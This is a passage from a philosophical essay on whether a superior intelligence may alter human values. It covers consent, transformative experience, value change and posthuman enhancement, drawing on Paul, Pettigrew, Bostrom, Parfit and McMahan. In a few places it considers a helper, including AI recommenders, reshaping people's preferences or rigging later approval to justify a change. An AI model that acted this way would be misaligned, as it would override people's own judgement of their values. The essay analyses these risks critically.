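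Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, distinguishes consent from gratitude. In an example he takes from the philosopher Donald VanDeVeer, a gang knocks a man out, which stops him from boarding a plane that later explodes. The man may be very glad this happened and still want the gang charged with assault. Chwang thinks consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. The altered humans' gratitude would therefore not be consent, though they would probably consent as well.

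Chwang agrees that brainwashing cannot produce valid consent, but he doesn't think the problem is that the consent comes after the act. If someone brainwashes a woman today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow, her consent is worthless even though it comes before the operation. If the victim had a view before the brainwashing, it should count for more than her view afterwards. Children who grow up in a cult are a harder case because they had no earlier view. Chwang judges their approval by how it came about, and considers it suspect if its cause bypassed their capacity to reason. He doesn't say exactly which causes are acceptable. This is an unfortunate gap, because ordinary parents also instil the values by which their children later judge them.

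The aliens' offer fails on both counts. The adults have already said no, and the procedure would change their minds without persuading them of anything. The aliens could reply that people should be bound by the decisions they make when they are thinking most clearly, and that the altered humans will think more clearly than anyone does now. Chwang describes a creature that has always liked wearing its red hat. During the only five unusually lucid minutes of its life, it decides the hat is demeaning and orders others never to let it wear the hat again. He has no firm view about whether they should obey. If the hat were poisonous, clear thinking would help the creature discover that, but it is less obvious that clear thinking can show that enjoying a hat is a mistake.

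Later approval isn't always necessary, either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a man who condemns the strangers who pulled him back from an unsafe bridge. His complaint doesn't make the rescue wrong if nobody knew he would object, but it does make further interference wrong. A helper can thus learn from later objections that it should stop. If the help removes people's ability to object, the helper loses that warning and will keep receiving thanks even if it has made a mistake.

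### Choices that nobody can preview

Chwang's argument works best when people know what they are agreeing to. The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know this for some of life's largest choices. She imagines a woman whose friends have all become vampires. They love it, and they tell her no human can understand what it is like. The woman can find out only by becoming a vampire, and by then she will have a vampire's tastes.

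Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. A transformative experience does both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. In another encyclopedia's article, also titled *Transformative Experience*, Crockett (2026) links the two parts more closely, so that what a person learns is what changes her. Many people change this way when they have children or go to war. The aliens' procedure would not change someone this way, because altering her nerves would change her preferences even if she learned nothing from it.

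Villiger (2024) distinguishes two difficulties for someone facing such a choice. She probably doesn't know what she will prefer afterwards, and she must decide whether to go by her past, present or transformed preferences. A superior intelligence could largely remove the first difficulty by predicting how she would rate her new life, but it could not settle which preferences should count, because knowing more about her mind would not answer that question.

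L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein apply this to public policy in *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2019). Defenders of nudges say that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgement. Paul and Sunstein point out that this standard gives no clear answer when the policy changes the judgement. Suppose a city closes its main street to cars. The shopkeepers are furious, but three years later most of them like it. They may have found out that customers arrive on foot, in which case they corrected a mistake and the later opinion is the better guide. Or they may merely have got used to it, and they might give the same answer in a survey either way.

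Paul suggests that a person can choose a transformative experience to discover who she will become. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) argues that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to make such a discovery, because these choices give them some authorship of their own lives. The right is stronger the more a choice affects someone's core values, so it takes far more to justify interfering with her decision to go to university than with her decision to try her first cheeseburger. Others may interfere only when something outweighs the right, as it clearly does when a man wants to find out what it is like to go on a killing spree.

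Akhlaghi writes about stopping people from changing, so the right he defends poses a problem for those who want everyone to stay as they are. If a woman freely asked the aliens to remove her capacity for pain, her neighbours would need a strong reason to prevent her. Even arguing with her might violate the right, since he counts rational persuasion as a form of interference. That rule seems too strict for friends, because a good friend would speak up. The rule is more plausible for a superior intelligence that can predict which argument will work.

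Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people have a right not to undergo transformative experiences, partly because self-authorship is important. A person may affirm the life she has already chosen by declining to become someone else. Silver adds that many supposed demands of morality would transform the people who met them, so meeting them means giving up this right as well as making a large sacrifice. A superior intelligence that asked people to let it make them kinder would also be asking them to give up this right.

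*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of Akhlaghi's account, including his claim that it copes better than its rivals with our inability to know in advance how such an experience will turn out. This criticism seems fair, since it is hard to judge whether something outweighs the right without some idea of what the experience will do to the person. But the value of self-authorship doesn't depend on the details of the right. Akhlaghi and Silver together would allow a superior intelligence to offer transformation to individuals but not to impose it on anyone. They say much less about changes that have to reach everybody at once, or about children whose parents choose for them.

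### Weighing earlier and later selves

If neither present nor later values should decide alone, both could count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person who expects her values to change should score each option by the values she holds at each time, weight the scores for each time, and add them up. Past selves can have some weight too. Someone who spent twenty years building an orchestra may owe it to her younger self not to abandon the orchestra as soon as she loses interest.

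Here is an invented example with only two periods. Leaving humanity alone scores 6 by people's present values and 6 by the values they would hold later if nobody interfered. Transformation scores 2 by present values, because people dread it, and 9 by the values they would hold once it had happened. If present values have weight *w* and later values have weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- **Leaving alone:** 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6
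- **Transformation:** 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

Transformation scores 9 − 7*w*, where *w* is the weight given to present values, and the alternative scores 6. Transformation therefore wins if *w* is less than 3/7, or about 43%. It loses by 5.5 to 6 with equal weights, and wins by 7.25 to 6 if present values have a weight of a quarter.

So two people could agree about every consequence of the aliens' offer and still disagree about whether to accept it. Pettigrew doesn't think that one way of weighting present and later selves is correct for everyone. One reason to give a later self less weight is that it has little in common with the present one, and how much that matters is a large question about personal identity.

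The method can be manipulated if a helper can choose the later values. Suppose the aliens adjust the procedure so that people emerge even more delighted and score the transformation at 20. Transformation now wins whenever *w* is below 7/9, although it is no better by anyone's present values than before. With enough skill, the aliens could make almost any change win. Later generations could also outvote the present one because there are more of them. If the present generation were one of a hundred with equal weights, its objections would count for 1%.

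It is also doubtful that the 2 and the 9 belong on the same scale. A person built to feel everything intensely might give high scores to many things, and it isn't clear that her 9 should count for more than a calm person's 6. Pettigrew wrote mainly for someone deciding about her own life, who has no reason to cheat. When a helper can set the later scores, a fairer rule would exclude the part of a score that comes from the helper having made people easier to please, but applying it would depend on the helper to report how large that part is.

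### Twenty small steps

Most people would notice if a helper offered to change everything they cared about at once. Soares worried about gradual change, where creatures approve each step but reach an outcome they would never have agreed to at the start.

Suppose that people usually mourn a dead husband or wife for twenty months. A helper offers a treatment that shortens mourning by one month, and people accept because a month makes little difference. Their grandchildren grow up thinking that nineteen months is normal, and they accept a similar offer. After twenty offers, widows and widowers feel nothing at the funeral. The first generation would have tolerated a minimum of twelve months and been appalled by none. The ninth offer takes mourning below that minimum, and by then everyone who held to it has died.

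People chose every step, but this doesn't mean they chose the result, because their standard changed each time. People who thought twenty months was normal preferred nineteen, and people who thought nineteen was normal preferred eighteen, but nobody ever compared twenty months with none and preferred none. One person with settled tastes who prefers B to A and C to B should also prefer C to A. That inference doesn't apply when tastes change between choices.

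The aliens could face the same problem. A reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter in which they set out their plan, asked what would happen if they kept meeting new species that all changed them in the same direction. Even if each compromise were fair, by the twentieth they might have values that the original Super Happy People would have found horrifying.

Giving the first generation a permanent veto would be a poor solution, because it would also block improvements that shocked them. The mourning case is objectionable because the helper could see where the steps were leading. It could have told the first generation that if their descendants kept accepting, nobody would grieve at all, which was the most important fact about the offer. People who knew this might have refused, stopped at twelve months, or decided that they didn't mind. For most of human history, nobody could have given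 such a warning, because nobody knew where such changes were leading.

### Four tests for growth

A helper would also be wrong to prevent people's values from ever changing, even though that would avoid all these problems. Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, called this difficulty the value change problem in a 2023 essay series. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence which changes happen. A video recommender might make its users' tastes simpler, because simple tastes are easier to predict. It might also harm them by holding them to the tastes they have already shown. The problem would arise with any powerful helper, because a helper wrongs people if it either causes an illegitimate change or prevents a legitimate one.

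In her view, the legitimacy of a change depends on the process behind it, and especially on how far the person can direct that process herself. There are four plausible tests for a process of this kind:

- **Reasons.** People change because they have come to understand something, and would not have changed if the reasons had been bad.
- **Endorsement.** Their earlier values approve of the process, even if they would not have predicted the result.
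- **Reversibility.** People can go back if they think they have made a mistake.
- **Control.** No single party decides what they will come to value.

The American philosopher Agnes Callard explains how someone can have reasons for acquiring values she doesn't yet hold. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a class in classical music because she wants to learn to love it. The student can't yet hear what is good about a symphony, and she may promise herself chocolate for staying awake until the end. But she knows chocolate is a poor reason for listening to music, and she expects to grasp a better one as she learns. Callard calls reasons of this kind proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person has only begun to understand. She thinks many of the changes Paul treats as leaps happen like this. People often grow into parenthood gradually, by imagining it and looking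 after other people's children long before they have a baby.

Someone could aspire, in Callard's sense, to suffer less, for example by spending years learning to meditate. Along the way, she could notice what she was losing and give up. The aliens' procedure would change her without her doing anything. But aspiration doesn't guarantee that a change is good. A cult recruit may also be working hard towards a wisdom he only dimly understands, and he needs other people to help him find out whether it is real.

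In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis gives the best-known argument about control, which is that humanity's power to remake itself is really the power of some people to remake others. He argues that if one generation could give its descendants whatever values it liked, those descendants would be weaker than any people before them, however advanced their machines. Lewis compares traditional teachers to grown birds that teach young ones to fly, and the new "conditioners" to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Teachers are subject to the values they pass on, but the conditioners treat all values as products they can manufacture, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

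A sincere helper is not quite a conditioner in Lewis's sense, since it has purposes beyond its own impulses and might hold itself to the values it taught. But his point about power still applies, because if the helper gets something wrong, it will also have decided what everyone thinks about the result.

The tests give these verdicts on four changes, where the drug is an antidepressant that a patient has asked for:

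| Change | Reasons | Endorsement | Reversibility | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Mostly, after early childhood | Yes for adults; small children have no view | Partly | Usually passes |
| Abolition of slavery | Largely, but force also played a part | Mixed | Yes | Passes |
| The drug | No | Yes | Usually | Passes |
| The aliens' offer | No | No | No | Fails |

Education usually looks more like growth than replacement, even though some of it doesn't work by reasoning and can't be undone. A baby doesn't learn Portuguese by being persuaded, and a girl who has learned to read can't decide to stop understanding street signs. But most pupils can argue with what they're taught, and they meet many teachers who disagree with each other. Calling a place a school doesn't guarantee this. Canada's residential schools cut children off from everyone who might have offered a different view,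 and most of the children's families would never have approved.

Abolitionists appealed to beliefs that many slaveholders professed, such as the equality of souls before God. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, described the trade in a widely read autobiography in 1789, and hundreds of thousands of people in Britain signed petitions against slavery. But it took a revolution to end slavery in Haiti and a civil war to end it in the United States. Enslaved people didn't need to be persuaded, and force was used to free them regardless of what their owners valued, so it doesn't count against abolition as an example of growth.

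Abolition also shows that a change can be an improvement whether or not it can be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. The first abolition would have been no worse if he had been unable to restore slavery. Keeping a change reversible is a good precaution because people are usually unsure whether they are making progress, but reversibility is not a sign of growth.

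The antidepressant works on the patient's brain without giving her a reason to feel better. If growth required reasons, her recovery would count as replacement, which seems absurd. She wanted to care about her friends again, she chose the treatment, and she can stop if it makes her feel like a stranger. If an employer secretly put a similar drug in his clerks' coffee to make them love filing, the change would fail every test, even if the chemistry were the same. So endorsement can make up for a missing reason, at least when the change can be reversed. Good reasons matter much more when a person's earlier values don't endorse the change.

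The aliens have one good argument, which is that a child in pain doesn't reflect on what the pain means and only wants it to stop. This troubles Akon, who wonders why humans only partly numb the area when a ten-year-old breaks a finger. The argument would be a good reason for humans to use more anaesthetic. But the aliens don't wait to see whether it persuades anyone, and they tell Akon that what humans have chosen matters less to them than it does to him.

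Another reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested a better offer, in which the aliens switch pain off by default but let anyone who wants it switch it back on. This would protect children while giving each adult control, and it would make the offer much more like the antidepressant. But people who had lost the capacity for pain might never want it back, because the procedure might leave them unable to see the point of it. Restoring pain automatically after a year and then asking people whether they want to keep it would be safer, because they would remember life without pain and again have the feelings that made them hesitate.

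### If some values are true

All four tests concern how people come to change. A moral realist will think they should also consider whether the new values are better. If realism is true, growth is change that brings people closer to the truth about what is good, and replacement is any change that doesn't. A forced change could then be growth. If pain has no value, the altered humans would know something that present humans don't, just as someone who learned by accident that the Earth goes round the Sun would still have learned it.

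For a realist, the tests mainly provide evidence about whether a change has brought people closer to the truth about value. People who change their minds for reasons, under many influences and with the option of going back, are more likely to reach the truth than people whose minds someone else has set. The tests would matter less if there were independent proof that the helper had found the truth about value, but such proof would be hard to get once the helper had altered the people who would judge it. A realist can also think that people have come to hold the right values in the wrong way. Someone who drugs a racist into treating people as equals has improved the racist's opinions but may still have wronged him.

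If realism is false, neither set of values is better independent of every point of view. The aliens' procedure would be a loss by present human values and a gain by the values of the altered humans. Present people would still have grounds for choosing between the two, though some people conclude otherwise, because they would be judging by the values they have, and by those values they would reject the procedure. A member of Akon's crew makes a similar point when he asks Akon whether he wants a life without pain or sorrow. Akon says he does not, really, and the crewman replies that Akon has judged and asks what else there is.

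Endorsement therefore matters much more for an anti-realist. "Growth" most naturally means a change supported by people's own deeper values, such as consistency, curiosity, or the wish to be less cruel. By this standard, someone who reached strange opinions because she had always wanted to follow the evidence would have grown. Even if the aliens' procedure produced perfect happiness, it would count as growth only if people came to want it through a process they already approved of.

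The two views agree more than this suggests. On both, secretly drugging the clerks is wrong and most education is acceptable. They differ over a helper that is right, or claims to be, about something humans would never accept through any process they endorse. A realist has to consider whether to trust it. An anti-realist can say there is nothing for the helper to be right about, though she might admit that it knows more about the consequences of people's choices.

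### Values that change without a helper

Someone might object that human values change enormously even without a superior intelligence's help. When the polling company Gallup asked Americans in 1958 about marriages between white and black people, 4% approved. In 1968, the year after the Supreme Court struck down the laws against such marriages, 20% did. Approval was still only 48% in 1991, but reached 94% in 2021. This change happened within one lifetime and would have dismayed most Americans of 1958. If people's values change even when they are left alone, it seems odd to refuse help because it would change those values.

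The objection is right that leaving humanity alone would not preserve its present values. Pettigrew's method should score the untouched future by the values people will have then, which might be very different from today's. In the invented example, we could no longer assume that leaving humanity alone scores 6 throughout.

But the change in American opinion does well on the four tests. Campaigners argued for it, and more people came to know couples they had only imagined. The change drew on a belief in equality that most Americans already professed. People could change their minds back, and no single party controlled the process, although courts and television had influence. Many people must have changed their own minds, because by 2021 about nine in ten Americans over fifty approved, and all of them had been at least twenty in 1991, when fewer than half of adults did. The deaths of older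 people therefore can't account for the whole change. None of this would excuse a helper that had moved approval from 4% to 94% overnight by altering people's brains, even though the result would have been just as good for the couples.

Changes that nobody controls can also go badly. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), the American economist Robin Hanson argues that cultures used to improve partly because there were thousands of them, and those with harmful customs died out or copied their neighbours. Now there are far fewer separate cultures, peace and wealth let failing ones survive, and values change faster. He compares this to the way small changes accumulate in a species when natural selection is too weak to remove them. His main example is falling fertility. More than half of all countries now have too few births to replace their populations, and he expects small religious groups with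 large families, such as the Amish, to become much more important in the long run.

Hanson judges a culture by whether it can survive, and a culture could survive very well by being cruel. Low birth rates may also partly reflect something good, if women are having the number of children they want. But his argument makes it hard to assume that values improve whenever people are left to themselves, since the reason no one controls a change may be that no one is paying attention to it.

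Yudkowsky's story has an example of this too. Humanity legalised rape some time in the last few centuries, and Akon thinks the old prohibition was prudish. One of his crew is five hundred years old and remembers life before the change. He and others his age were so horrified by the new law that they nearly attempted a coup. Akon can't understand why, and he is content with the values he grew up with, which humans developed without alien interference.

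## Would humans gain by becoming something greater?

A change in someone's values can count as growth and still do her little good. Suppose a woman freely chooses, for good reasons, to become far more capable than any human. The resulting being may have a wonderful life, but that doesn't settle whether the woman is living it or has been replaced by someone else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) that most people now alive could gain by becoming posthuman. He calls a capacity posthuman if it greatly exceeds what any living human could reach without new technology, and a being posthuman if it has at least one such capacity. By this definition, a woman who is still fit at 170 is posthuman even if she is otherwise ordinary. Bostrom considers three capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition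 includes memory, reasoning and the ability to appreciate things like music and jokes. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to other people. He sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society, much as assuming a capable helper does.

### Why more might be better

Many people say they would not want to live very long. In one survey Bostrom cites, only 27% wanted to reach 100. Yet 64% of the same people said living to 100 would be worth eating carefully, exercising regularly, and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people treat the first question as a chance to show that they have come to terms with death. Perhaps the second also made them picture a healthier old age. He gives more weight to the answers of people who are already old. Among 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health,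 and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve.

Bostrom's argument about cognition is similar. Gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with little talent, which suggests that people who have made one gain still value the next. It would be odd if further gains stopped being worthwhile exactly at the limit of human ability. He says his evidence is anecdotal, and he admits in a note that some musicians may be good because they always cared unusually about music. If so, their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what a tone-deaf person is missing. The argument about healthspan is stronger, because people do not reach eighty by especially wanting to be that old.

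On emotion, Bostrom points out that small children cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Adults may likewise fail to see the value of feelings that no human brain can produce. He also imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and it would be surprising if all that land held nothing of value. Similarly, posthumans could live in so many more ways than humans can that some of those lives are probably very good. Many may be dreadful, but Bostrom claims only that some are good, and a capable helper could avoid the dreadful ones.

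The comparison is flawed because a villager who crosses the ridge is still the same person, while a human who becomes something greater might not be. Bostrom recognises this problem. In his example, Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards, but Bloggs would not gain by turning into Haydn, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality, and nobody recognisably Bloggs would be left to benefit.

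Bostrom thinks someone could become posthuman and remain the same person. The case for this is strongest if the change adds abilities without removing old ones, happens gradually, and has the person's free and competent agreement at each step. She should still be able to use her old abilities from time to time, and should keep her memories and many of her relationships and basic desires. The change should also make sense as part of her life story. He does not think every condition is necessary, since people remain themselves when they migrate or convert to a new religion, even though these changes don't meet such strict standards.

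He also compares the change to growing up. An adult remembers nothing of being a baby and has quite different interests, yet nobody thinks it is bad for babies to grow up. If humans normally matured into posthumans, we would regard stopping at the human stage as a misfortune. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every great change is a kind of death. But growing up takes away almost nothing a baby cares about, while an adult who became posthuman could lose much more, such as a marriage, a half-written novel or a friend of forty years.

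### Agar's limit

Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might be bad for a man who is devoted to his wife, if what she wants most is for him not to do it. He considers this a special case, because people could keep most of their commitments and might even keep them better. The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks such losses would be normal.

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves important abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". He rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond that. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, illustrates the difference with running. A drug that lets someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds may be debatable, but implants that let her run like a cheetah are certainly radical.

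Agar argues that people value achievements they can engage with from the inside. As Brennan (2023) explains in *Weak transhumanism*, Agar thinks a radically enhanced person would find her earlier experiences and achievements boring and irrelevant, and would forget them more easily because they no longer seemed important. Her past self would in effect have died. She might be delighted with the result, but Agar thinks she should decide whether to be enhanced by the values she has beforehand.

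He illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), in which aliens take over sleeping humans. The victims keep their memories but lose love, ambition and faith, and they sincerely recommend the change to everyone else. In another example, a chip gives a chess player the abilities of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. The player could then compete with the machine, but he would never have Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years.

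One answer is that enhanced people would find new things to enjoy. A review of Agar's second book on the subject, *Truly Human Enhancement*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this point about scientists, who could move on to harder problems if ours bored them. That removes the worry that enhanced people's lives would be dull, but it doesn't help someone who asks what will happen to the things she loves now.

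Bostrom's better answer is that she need not stop loving them, just as someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. This is plausible for folk songs and sunsets, but less so for a friendship between equals. If a woman's oldest friend came to seem to her as a four-year-old seems to an adult, she might still love him and look after him, but they could hardly go on arguing about politics as they used to.

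Agar also doubts that human memory could preserve a person's identity for more than 200 years. The reviewer replies that enhancement might strengthen memory too, which seems right if the helper can rebuild brains. But the body snatchers' victims remember everything, so a good memory is not enough to preserve identity.

Blackford questions whether the values Agar appeals to include a wish to remain human, since people have always been frustrated by their limits. Even so, he recommends that people change themselves gradually. The first radically enhanced people would have no examples to observe, unlike a medical student, who can see what doctors are like before she decides to become one. A helper that had already transformed other species could tell them a good deal, but not exactly what the change would be like for a human.

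Agar draws his line by how far abilities increase, but the harm he describes is the loss of attachments, and either can happen without the other. A treatment that stopped a man from ageing would give him a posthuman healthspan, but he would still have the same wife and opinions the next day. A treatment that made him as emotionally cold as the coldest person now living would keep him well within the human range, but it might end his marriage. To judge whether he gains from a treatment, we therefore need to know how much of his character and attachments he would keep.

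### What matters in survival

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave an influential argument that identity is not what matters when we care about surviving. He imagines that surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and that both patients wake up with the man's memories and character. The man can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one of them rather than the other. Yet this is surely not as bad for him as death, because each patient has everything that would have counted as the man's survival if the other operation had failed.

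He thinks psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter. Two stages of a life are connected by direct links, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, a desire or a trait. There can be more or fewer of these links, so connectedness comes in degrees, unlike identity. Two stages are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections join them. A woman of eighty may have few direct links with herself at eight, but she has many with herself at seventy-nine, who had many with herself at seventy-eight, and so on.

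In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that he will grow selfish. So he signs a document giving it away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The older man would remember saying this, but the psychological links that the younger man cares about most would be gone.

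Caring less about a distant self for this reason is different from caring less about the future because it is far off. Parfit (1984) notes in *Rationality and Time* that all plausible theories of self-interest allow us to discount a future good because it is uncertain, but not merely because it is remote.

### McMahan's discount

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan developed a related idea in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He separates whether a future person will be me from how much reason I now have to care about that person. According to *Permissible Killing*, connectedness has no bearing on identity in McMahan's view. If the same parts of someone's brain go on supporting consciousness, she has a basis for concern about her future, but how strong that concern should be depends mainly on psychological unity. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book explains that unity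 depends on how much of a mental life continues, how rich it is, and how far its parts refer to one another.

McMahan calls the resulting stake in a future benefit a time-relative interest. *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) gives the example of an early embryo, which has no psychology and so no such interest in the life ahead of it. A newborn has a slight one. McMahan presents the account as one about what people lose by dying, but it extends naturally to transformation. If weak links reduce what someone loses by missing a future, they should also reduce what she gains by getting it. The account also gives a reason for choosing one of Pettigrew's weights over another.

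Suppose the helper offers a woman two changes. The larger would bring benefits worth 100 to the person who enjoys them, but her connectedness to that person is only 0.2, so they count as 20 for her now. The smaller would bring benefits worth 30, but her connectedness is 0.9, so they count as 27. The smaller change is therefore better for her, even though the larger brings more than three times as much benefit.

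This calculation is still too kind to the larger change. It discounts only the extra benefits, but the ordinary good things in her life would also go to someone who is barely connected to her. Suppose the life ahead of her would be worth 100 without any change, and that she would have a connectedness of 0.9 to her later self:

| Option | Worth of the life ahead | Connectedness | Worth to her now |
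|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Smaller change | 130 | 0.9 | 117 |
| Larger change | 200 | 0.2 | 40 |

The smaller change still leaves her 27 better off, but the larger one now leaves her 50 worse off. The larger change would benefit her only if the transformed life were worth more than 450, which is four and a half times the value of the life she already expects. If she were going to die tonight, however, the larger change would be good for her, because it would be worth 40 and refusing it would be worth nothing.

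Nobody can measure connectedness precisely, and people would disagree about how to count it. If a man keeps all his memories but stops loving his children, how much of himself he has kept depends on how much weight we give to memory and to love. The example of the body snatchers is a good reason to give love a lot of weight.

A more serious objection concerns children's education. A two-year-old is only weakly connected to herself at forty, so she has only a slight time-relative interest in being able to read at that age, yet it would be absurd to neglect her education for that reason. The obvious explanation is that there will be a woman of forty who cares a great deal about whether she can read. A helper could likewise argue that transformed people will care a great deal about their splendid lives.

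But the woman of forty will be there whether or not anyone teaches her to read, and if nobody does, she will be worse off. If the helper leaves an adult alone, there will never be a transformed version of her who misses anything. This makes it more reasonable to discount the benefits of transformation than those of schooling. (Whether anyone's future gladness can be a reason to bring her about is close to the non-identity problem in population ethics.)

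### Does it help to go slowly?

Suppose the helper spreads the larger change over fifteen steps, each of which preserves nine tenths of the woman's remaining links with her original self. After the last step, her connectedness to that self is 0.9^15, or about 0.2. She ends up as far from her original self as if the helper had changed her overnight. In this respect, going slowly only makes the problem harder to notice, as it did when mourning shrank by a month at a time.

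It does help in other ways. After five steps her connectedness is still about 0.6, so the early benefits go to someone much like her. She can stop if she dislikes what is happening. The chain of overlapping links also stays intact, and Parfit thinks both this continuity and direct connectedness matter.

Most importantly, people drift away from their earlier selves anyway. If forty years of ordinary life would reduce her connectedness to 0.3, a transformation that reduced it to 0.2 over the same forty years would take away little more than she would have lost anyway. A sudden change would take away tomorrow what she would otherwise have kept for decades. So a change avoids much of the loss if it is no faster than ordinary drift.

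The speed of a change matters less than what it preserves. If the helper sharpened a person's mind overnight but left her loves, plans and memories in place, she would keep more of herself than someone who lost them gradually over a century. Bostrom's conditions include both gradual change and the survival of old desires and relationships, but their survival matters more to whether the gains are hers.

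Brennan proposes going more slowly still. Each generation would accept only moderate enhancements. The next would start from that level, receiving some of the enhancements before birth or in infancy, when there is little identity to disrupt. If the only available next step were radical, people should not take it. After enough generations, humans could far exceed anyone now alive without anyone having lived through a radical change.

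This protects each person very well, but the people who start the process would get only a moderate improvement, and their distant descendants would get the posthuman lives. It therefore doesn't show that existing people could benefit from becoming posthuman. Brennan also concedes that humanity might lose something that no individual loses, because the descendants could care as little about our history as we do about that of *Homo erectus*. He thinks the improvement would make up for this loss.

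Brennan makes one exception, for people who had refused enhancement, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, and who might later want to catch up in a single leap. He would let them do so, with careful checks on their consent, and says they may choose to "psychologically euthanise" themselves. It is strange to call this a benefit, but it might be one for someone who could no longer take part in the life around her.

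### Turning a chimpanzee into a person

Humans could be the helper to other animals. George Dvorsky, a Canadian transhumanist, argues in *All Together Now* (2021) that if people learn to raise their own intelligence, they should do the same for apes, elephants and dolphins. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome biological limits. Another transhumanist, James Hughes, asks in Vice's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We?* whether humans owe these "adjacent species" enough intelligence to escape from human custody.

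Chimpanzees could not understand the question of whether they want to be uplifted, so Dvorsky tries to infer their consent. He borrows from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in society. Dvorsky would hide their species as well. He thinks anyone who might turn out to be an ape in a world run by humans would insist on uplift, so humans can assume that apes agree to it.

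But this describes how a person would feel in an ape's position, shut out of politics and conversation. A chimpanzee misses neither. It has reason to fear cages and the loss of its forest, but humans could protect it from both without altering its brain. The argument would also let a superior intelligence assume that humans consent to transformation, on the ground that nobody would choose to be a mere human among greater minds, even though it could ask them.

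The British bioethicist Sarah Chan poses a harder puzzle. If a human baby were going to have the mind of a chimpanzee, and a safe treatment could prevent this, most people would think he should have it, yet they feel no such duty to a baby chimpanzee. McMahan's discount doesn't explain the difference, since neither baby has more than a slight connection to the person he might become. A better explanation is that the human baby will grow up among people who talk, while the young chimpanzee has a mother and a group it can live with perfectly well. That would change if a society of talking chimpanzees already existed, so uplifting the first few would be much harder to defend than uplifting later ones.

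An adult chimpanzee would have more to lose from uplift than a baby would. A twenty-year-old female, for example, might have a mother, a daughter and a middling rank in her group. Dvorsky admits that after uplift she would be, for practical purposes, "a new person", but he argues that if her memories continue, she will look back on her old life as an adult looks back on childhood. Even so, she might now find grooming tedious, and she couldn't explain to her daughter what had happened.

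On McMahan's view, she is still the same individual and has not died, as long as her brain has kept supporting consciousness. She has gained something, but much less than the richness of her new life suggests, because the chimpanzee she was had only a small stake in that life.

Awkwardly, the discount would make uplift easier to justify for animals that cannot object to it than for humans who can. McMahan thinks most animals have weaker psychological unity than people, which is one reason he thinks death is less bad for them. Suppose the chimpanzee's connectedness is 0.4 to her ordinary future and 0.2 to her uplifted one. The new life then needs to be only a little more than twice as good to benefit her, compared with four and a half times as good for the woman. But even if uplift would benefit the chimpanzee, that doesn't by itself give anyone permission to impose it.

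Humans also differ from plants and other animals in a way that favours transformation. Bostrom considers the objection that becoming posthuman cannot be good for a human, just as becoming a rhododendron would not be good for a clover. He replies that people, unlike plants, have interests based partly on what they are interested in. A woman who has struggled with physics can want to understand more than her brain allows, whereas a chimpanzee can want more figs but not algebra. Another of his essays, *Transhumanist Values*, points out that we may be as unable to imagine posthuman life as chimpanzees are to imagine ours. That seems true of the details, but some posthuman goods would still satisfy wishes that humans have now.

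Others would not go nearly as far as making animals into persons. *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* reports a "Great Ape Test" proposed by Thomas Baldwin, a philosopher at the University of York, who says scientists should hold off if modified monkeys start to acquire chimpanzee-like abilities. Dvorsky replies to his critics in Futurismic's *Uplift ethics, round two* that uplift need not make animals human, although he thinks speech and complex language would be important additions.

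Dvorsky also describes a gentler kind of help. In 2005, researchers in Iowa moved eight bonobos into a house with eighteen rooms, a kitchen, musical instruments, and touchscreens with more than 250 symbols. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf doubted that the animals would ever master grammar or think about the past and future. If he was right, this kind of help can achieve only a limited amount. But a bonobo who learns to ask for a snack gains something she already wanted and is still interested in other bonobos.

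Dvorsky would test whether uplift is worth having by trying it on a few animals and letting them speak for their species. An uplifted chimpanzee could describe its earlier life from memory, which nobody else can do, but it would judge that life by its new tastes. A superior intelligence that transformed human volunteers would have a better test, because it could ask them beforehand what they most wanted to keep, and their families and friends could say afterwards how much of it was left.

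## Is there reason to keep humanity as it is?

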